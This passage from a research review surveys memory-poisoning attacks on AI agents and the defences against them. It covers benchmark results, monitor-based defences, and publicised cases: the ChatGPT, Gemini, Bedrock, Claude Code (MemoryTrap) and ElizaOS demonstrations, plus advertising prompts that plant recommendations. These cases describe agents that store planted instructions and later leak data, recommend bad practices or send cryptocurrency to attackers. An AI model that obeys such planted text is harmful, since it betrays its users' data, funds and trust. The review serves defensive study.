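| The newer environment is at the attacker's address | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.53 | Stored |

The check stops the direct version but lets all three parts of the divided version into memory. An agent that later retrieves them together may send the software to the attacker's server when the user asks for the faster environment.

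The results follow this pattern. The table gives the share of later answers that matched the attacker's goal, averaged over the ten models.

| Defence | Harmful alone | Harmful in combination | Dormant | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% | 62.55% |
| Consistency check | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% | 20.09% |
| Filter for unusual records | 41.07% | 20.41% | 54.07% | 43.39% |
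| Language model judges each record | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% | 17.84% |
| Lower ranking for less trusted sources | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% | 52.42% |
| Consistency check, filter and ranking together | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% | 10.70% |

Ranking records by source hardly affected attacks that used a single record, but it cut combination attacks, which divide a message across several records, by two thirds. The agent retrieved only three records at a time, so pushing one part of the message out of the top three could break the attack. A lone poisoned record can still be among the three best matches even with a penalty for its source.

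The researchers also traced what happened to the poison under the defences that act before storage. They found that 38.59% of combination attacks failed because the system stored all the parts but didn't retrieve them together. When it did retrieve them together, they contributed to the harmful answer 83.6% of the time. Part of the apparent protection therefore came from incomplete retrieval, and a system that retrieves more records would lose that part. In the benchmark's tests without a defence, combination attacks succeeded much more often as the system retrieved more records.

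Accuracy on clean tasks was only slightly lower with the three defences together (93.77%) than without any (94.40%). But the consistency check and the filter let the ordinary background facts into the store without examining them, so these results don't measure how often the two defences would reject a genuine update. If the production server really did move, a true record of the move would get the same risk of 0.82 as the false one. In a separate control, rejecting every new record cut attack success to 3.70%, but the agent then solved only 2.20% of tasks that depended on new information.

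### Provenance helps, but ranking by it is hard to tune

The content of a record can't show whether a change of address is real, but the record's source may help. *SMSR* (2026) makes this argument formally for any fixed filter that runs at retrieval and uses only the text of the record and the query. Some harmful record will pass such a filter if the attacker has unlimited attempts and can always write fluent text whose embedding is close to the expected query. These filters therefore can't guarantee protection, though they may still be useful against ordinary attackers. The paper concludes that the system must note the source when it writes the record.

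It is less clear how the system should use that note. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested a ranking formula that subtracts points from records with untrusted sources. A content screen had let through all 360 poisoned records, so the ranking was the only remaining defense. At its original weight, the penalty made no measurable difference. After a correction, the penalty was 0.245 points, compared with a maximum of 0.45 points for similarity to the query.

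If points rise in proportion to similarity, an untrusted record that matches the query perfectly keeps 0.45 − 0.245 = 0.205 points. A trusted record needs a similarity of only 0.46 to beat it. In one test of 120 questions, none of the records with the needed evidence survived the ranking, and accuracy fell to 4.17%. The paper concludes that this kind of penalty has no usable setting under the conditions it measured. It proposes reserving some retrieval places by source, but this is untested.

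*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a cap on how much weight a record from a weak source can have. The cap stopped the attack but also hindered true corrections from the same weak source. When the stored information was wrong and the weak source was right, accuracy averaged 54% with the cap and 100% without it.

The attack also returned to 100% success when the poison passed through a tool the agent trusted, because the record inherited the tool's trust level. Success fell back to 0% only when the system kept the original, untrusted source attached to the content. The tests used synthetic data, and the paper leaves tracking sources through real tools to future work.

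The agent's own summaries cause the same problem. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that a summary of a poisoned page is a genuine summary by the agent, so its text doesn't reveal the poisoning. Its system therefore signs a trust label for each record and stores links to the records the agent derived it from. Signatures alone would not be enough, for the reason given earlier about signed experiences. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) adds that a hijacked plugin with permission to write to memory can store false records with valid signatures.

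### Comparing the retrieved records with one another

A system can also look for outliers among the records it retrieves. In *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the agent retrieves four records and reasons about the query separately with each one. The defence reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of entities and relations, scores how much each chain differs from the others, and discards records whose score is above a threshold. It saves the rejected chains as "lessons" in a separate store. Before acting, the agent checks its plan against similar lessons and revises the plan if it finds any.

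The table shows the results against AgentPoison, without and with the defence. DPR and REALM are the two embedders used in the tests.

| Model and embedder | Health records, attack success | Health records, accuracy | Question answering, attack success | Question answering, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% → 36.2% | 83.0% → 71.3% | 36.0% → 23.3% | 63.0% → 76.7% |
| Llama 8B, DPR | 100% → 36.2% | 62.5% → 63.8% | 48.1% → 42.9% | 51.9% → 66.0% |
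| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% → 12.8% | 76.6% → 75.1% | 28.2% → 18.0% | 71.1% → 77.3% |
| Llama 8B, REALM | 100% → 6.4% | 48.9% → 39.2% | 53.8% → 34.4% | 59.5% → 54.2% |

The abstract reports a cut in attack success of over 95% with minimal loss of performance. That matches the retrieval of planted records on the health agent, which fell from 100% to about 2%, but not the end-to-end results above. MINJA's success rate on multiple-choice questions fell from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama. Accuracy rose in three of the four question-answering set-ups but fell by about 10 to 12 points in two of the health set-ups.

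Retrieving more records made the comparison more reliable. In one set-up, raising the number from two to eight reduced end-to-end attack success from 42.1% to 4.3% and improved accuracy from 46.8% to 66.0%. The same change would help an attacker who divides a message across several records, so the best number depends on the expected attack. Retrieving more records also requires more computation, since the agent reasons about each one separately.

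A defence that compares retrieved records works only if most of them are genuine. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack, FARMA, that floods the store with forged records that agree with one another, so they become the consensus and the defence fails. The defence also has nothing to compare when the agent retrieves only one record, and the adapted version in the *MemForm* tests then skips the check.

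### A second memory that watches the agent's actions

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, keep a separate memory for safety information that the agent itself never reads. At each step t, a manager model M updates the shadow memory m from the latest interaction s, and a judge J decides whether the agent may take its proposed action a:

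mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁)

decision = J(aₜ, given mₜ)

For example, the shadow memory might record that the agent opened a confidential document and then looked up an outside contact. The judge can then block the email that would send the document, even though each step looks routine on its own.

A small model, Qwen3-4B, played both roles after training. The success rate of attacks that chained harmless-looking tool calls fell from 100% to 8.3%, and the agent still completed 94.4% of ordinary tasks. The shadow memory used about 7,000 extra tokens per task, compared with 12,900 for a judge that read the whole history. Before training, the same model blocked every action, including legitimate ones.

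These results don't show that the method stops memory poisoning, which is explicitly outside its scope. If a false record leads an agent to forward invoices to a strange address, a judge might block the action. But if the record presents the forwarding as the user's preference, it may look authorised.

Attackers can also target the shadow memory. Wang and colleagues let attackers write text meant to make the manager record a harmful action as approved. The trained system let through 8.3% of these attacks, and 12.5% when the attackers also targeted the judge. The untrained version, which had previously blocked every attack, let through 25.0% and 37.5%.

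### Quarantine and clean-up

When every check fails, someone has to remove the poison without losing the rest of the memory. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, reports a test with 30 planted records. It scores each clean-up procedure as

recovery = harmonic mean of (poison removed, useful records kept) × share of poison that stays gone

The score uses the harmonic mean of the share of poison removed and the share of useful records kept, so doing nothing and wiping the whole store both score zero. A procedure that removed 80% of the poison, kept 90% of the useful records and had 90% of the removed poison stay gone would score about 0.76. The best of the seven procedures tested deleted everything from untrusted sources and scored 0.64. It removed direct, dormant and procedural poison, as well as poison that had passed through another source.

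No automatic procedure could remove an instruction embedded in an otherwise genuine record from a trusted source without harming the rest of the store, because deleting the record would also delete the true fact beside the instruction. The system instead quarantines such records for a person to review.

Deletion works well when the operator knows which records to delete. In the *MemPoison* tests, removing the planted records from the store and repeating the search restored the correct answer in 90% to 96% of the cases where the poison had changed it. For poison that has spread into skills, Lin and colleagues describe a system, Zep Agent Skills, that links the parts of each skill to the task records that support them. If someone deletes one of those records, the system withdraws the skill from search until it is repaired.

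## Has memory poisoning happened outside the laboratory?

Researchers ran nearly all the attacks described above in benchmarks or on agents they had set up for testing. Outside that setting, security researchers have poisoned the memory of several products to show that it can be done, and companies have tried to plant advertising in the memories of ordinary users. A malware campaign in May 2026 also raised the risk of tampering with the instruction files that coding agents load in every session. No public report on these cases names a victim who lost something because an agent acted on a poisoned record.

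### ChatGPT and Gemini

Security researcher Johann Rehberger tested ChatGPT's memory soon after OpenAI introduced it and published the results in May 2024 in *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. He tried to get a stranger's text into a chat in three ways: a linked Google Doc, an uploaded image and a web page. When the user linked the Google Doc, ChatGPT stored each bullet point in it as a memory and used those memories in a new conversation. The image also worked. The web page failed at first because ChatGPT read it but didn't call its memory tool. It worked a few times when the page asked for a picture first and then a memory.

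ChatGPT showed a "Memory updated" notice whenever it saved something, so an attentive user could have noticed the change. OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability. He objected that the attack corrupts the user's stored profile and every later chat.

In June 2024 he reported another attack to OpenAI that used a planted memory to leak data. In Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a website plants a standing instruction to load an invisible image from the attacker's server, with the user's messages in the image's address. Loading the image sends the messages to the attacker. ChatGPT's macOS app carried its memories into new chats, so one visit to the page exposed all later conversations.

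OpenAI already had a check for unsafe image addresses, but at first only in the web version. Version 1.2024.247 of the macOS app closed the leak in September 2024. The fix blocked one use of a poisoned memory, but websites could still write memories.

Google's Gemini generally would not call its memory tool while it was reading untrusted content. Rehberger got around this in late 2024, reported it to Google that December and published the method in early 2025 as *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* on Embrace The Red. He uploaded a document about Albert Einstein that contained hidden instructions. Gemini's summary then ended with a condition (if the user gives a certain short answer, save these facts) and a question that invited the answer. When he said yes, Gemini treated the save as his own request. It stored that he was 102 years old and believed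 the earth was flat, and it used the false age when he later asked about his age.

Dash and colleagues later found that agents store this kind of conditional command more readily than an open order. The "yes" causes the write to memory but plays no part in retrieval, so it is not a trigger in AgentPoison's sense.

Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low, and left open whether it would fix the problem. The low likelihood rating is partly justified, because the victim has to upload the document, keep chatting and overlook the notice that Gemini displays when it saves a memory. But similar attacks still worked in 2026, when Pulipaka and colleagues planted memories through documents in live products.

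### A travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock is a cloud service on which developers build agents. If the developer turns on memory, a model summarises each session when it ends, and the summary becomes part of the system instructions in later sessions. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked that summary in October 2025. *When AI Remembers Too Much* describes the attack on a travel assistant that the team built with Amazon's default prompts and a separate memory for each user.

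The attacker's web page lists national parks and their nearest airports, with hidden text underneath. The attacker persuades the victim to give the chatbot the link. The conversation looks normal because the hidden text targets the model that summarises it. That model receives the conversation between a pair of tags. The page contains forged copies of those tags, so the attacker's text appears to be outside the conversation, with the model's own instructions. The model copies the text into the summary under an invented heading. When the victim returns days later to book a flight, the agent books it and also sends the details to the attacker's server, encoded in a web address that it fetches.

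Separate memories didn't help here, because the victim brought the page in. Unit 42 reports one worked example, with no success rate, and ran it with Amazon's filter, Bedrock Guardrails, switched off. Amazon replied that the filter's policy against prompt attacks provides effective protection. Unit 42 accepts that the filter and a default screening prompt would mitigate this particular attack, and it doesn't call the problem a flaw in Bedrock. There was no patch as a result, and protection depends on each developer's settings. Forged tags are easy to look for, but a plain false statement would probably be harder to catch, judging by the detection results from Dash and colleagues.

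IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a similar proof of concept that the security company Forcepoint published in August 2026. The attacker doesn't have to send anyone a link, because the agent finds the malicious page while browsing. The page is an official-looking travel advisory that ranks well in searches. Before the model reads it, a separate program converts it to plain text, including the hidden text. The agent stores the hidden part as a useful fact and later recommends the attacker's fake travel provider.

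### MemoryTrap on Claude Code

Cisco attacked Claude Code through the software packages that programmers install. A co-lead of OWASP's entry on memory poisoning, who took part in the work, calls the attack MemoryTrap in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*.

The user asks Claude Code to set up a repository, and Claude offers to install the packages it needs from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. These packages can run scripts during installation, so once the user approves, the attacker's script overwrites the memory file of every project on the machine. It also changes a setting to add the attacker's text to every prompt, and edits the user's command-line configuration to turn Claude Code's memory back on at each launch, even if the user has disabled it.

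The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to start every reply with a fixed phrase, and Claude complied every time. They then planted bad security practices, presented as project requirements. When asked where to keep an API key (a password that one program uses to access another), Claude recommended a source file that the whole team shares, advised against the safer options and gave no warning.

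Since version 2.1.50, Claude Code no longer puts user memories in the system prompt, so a planted rule carries less authority. Anthropic holds that software running under the user's account may change settings and memories, and that users are responsible for checking what they install, so a malicious script can still rewrite the files.

The objection to MemoryGraft applies here too, since an attacker who can run a script on a programmer's computer could just steal the keys. Poisoned memory adds bad advice that persists in later sessions and other projects. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Idan Habler of Cisco warns that one poisoned record can also spread to other users and to subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts. Cisco's published test covers only one user's projects and sessions.

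### Fake memories in cryptocurrency agents

ElizaOS is an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Bots built with it manage over $25 million in total, according to *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Princeton University. The agents in the study keep one memory for all the platforms they work on.

In one demonstration, an attacker sends an agent a message on the chat service Discord with instructions about where to send payments, followed by an ordinary question. The agent answers only the question but stores the whole message. Another user on X later asks the same agent to transfer some ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. The agent retrieves the stored message along with the rest of its history and sends the ether to the attacker's address.

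Patlan and colleagues also got an agent to send them real cryptocurrency on Ethereum's main network, but they did so with ordinary prompt injection through a reply on X, which did not involve memory. Wrapping outside text in tags and telling the model to distrust it stopped the prompt injection but not the memory attack, probably because the text comes back as part of the agent's own history, where nothing marks it as coming from an outside source. In a benchmark of more than 150 blockchain tasks and 500 attack cases, defences written into the prompt were again insufficient. Further training of the model made the attacks succeed substantially less often and kept the agent useful on single-step tasks.

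Shaw Walters, who created ElizaOS, responded that operators can require validation and authentication before an agent pays anyone (Tech Brew, 2025). Authenticating the user would not stop this attack, because the second user is genuine and wants to make a transfer. Operators could stop it by checking the recipient, for example with a list of approved addresses or a confirmation screen that shows the destination. Each operator would have to add such a check to their own agent, and the framework's memory would be as easy to poison as before.

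### Companies that plant recommendations

The clearest evidence from outside the laboratory comes from advertising. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported on websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens an assistant such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude and automatically fills in a prompt contained in the link's address. The prompt includes a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft calls this AI Recommendation Poisoning.

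Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct memory-poisoning prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. The most aggressive prompts tried to store whole paragraphs of marketing copy. All of the companies were real businesses, not hackers or scammers, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools such as CiteMET, a package of ready-made button code that its promoters describe as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

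The count covers prompts, and Microsoft doesn't say how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the recommendation or how many later answers changed. It says only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier behaviours in its own Copilot. Its examples of harm are hypothetical, such as a finance chief who signs a contract with a vendor the assistant was primed to favour.

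The count may also miss some attempts. The search that Microsoft recommends to security teams looks for words such as "remember" and "trusted" in the link. If its researchers searched the same way, they would have missed links that only state a flattering claim, which the assistant may save without being told to.

This delivery route makes some defences useless because the poisoned text arrives as the user's own message. A system can at least try to label text from documents and web pages as outside content, but an instruction to form no memories from outside content would not apply to a user's message. A confirmation step before each save would still work. The user can also see the prompt by hovering over the link, though few people are likely to read the end of a long web address.

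Microsoft also points out that many of the sites have comment sections or forums, so an assistant that has stored a site as authoritative may trust whatever strangers post there equally.

### TrapDoor and the files that agents obey

In May 2026 the security company Socket found a set of malicious packages that it named TrapDoor. The Hacker News (2026) reports more than 34 packages in over 384 versions across the npm, Python and Rust registries, the earliest of which appeared on May 22. The packages steal cryptocurrency wallets, cloud credentials and other secrets from programmers, including those who work on AI.

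The link to agents is through instruction files. SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, tells potential victims to check for unexpected changes to .cursorrules and CLAUDE.md, which hold standing instructions for the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code. People usually write these files by hand, whereas Claude Code keeps its own notes in the separate memory files that Cisco's script overwrote. Tampering with the instruction files has much the same effect as memory poisoning, since the planted text loads every time the agent starts work on the project. It isn't memory poisoning in the strict sense, because the agent didn't store the text in an earlier session. SOCRadar adds that a small change can matter a great deal if it persists in a template that many projects use.

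According to SOCRadar, public reporting doesn't provide a definitive list of TrapDoor's victims or the size of their losses. Even a confirmed theft would be hard to attribute to the agent, because the packages also search the computer for credentials on their own.

### Which families have appeared

| Case | Evidence | Closest family |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gemini, Bedrock and Forcepoint's travel assistant | Demonstration | Outside content |
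| ElizaOS | Demonstration | Query-only, though it plants an instruction and not worked examples |
| Claude Code (MemoryTrap) | Demonstration | Outside content by what it plants, MemoryGraft by its use of code |
| "Summarize with AI" links | Attempts on real users | Outside content, delivered as the user's own message |
| TrapDoor | Malware in circulation | As for Claude Code, if instruction files count as memory |

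There is no public case of a trigger attack like AgentPoison on a product or by a real attacker. This is unsurprising, because the attacker would need write access to the memory store and a victim who uses the right phrase. Attacks that plant fabricated successes have also appeared only in the researchers' own tests on agent software. The ElizaOS demonstration comes closest to MINJA, because the attacker is an ordinary user of an agent with shared memory, but nobody has reported a real attacker using this method.

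Microsoft said the technique was probably already widespread. It based this on the advertising prompts, which all came from real businesses, so its assessment does not show how often criminals poison an agent's memory.

The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that nobody has been harmed. The harm comes in a later session than the poisoning, the assistant's answer looks normal, and few people check what it has stored. A company that bought the wrong software on an assistant's advice would have little reason to suspect that the assistant's memory had been poisoned.

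There are also reasons to think the attacks really are rare. An attacker who controls an agent for one session can often take what they want immediately. Delivery is also harder in practice than in a benchmark. The tests of MemGhost, the attack that needs a single email, begin with the email already in the inbox (The Hacker News, *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents*, 2026), so they don't show whether it would get past a spam filter. The advertisers avoid that problem by putting a button on their own websites for visitors to click.
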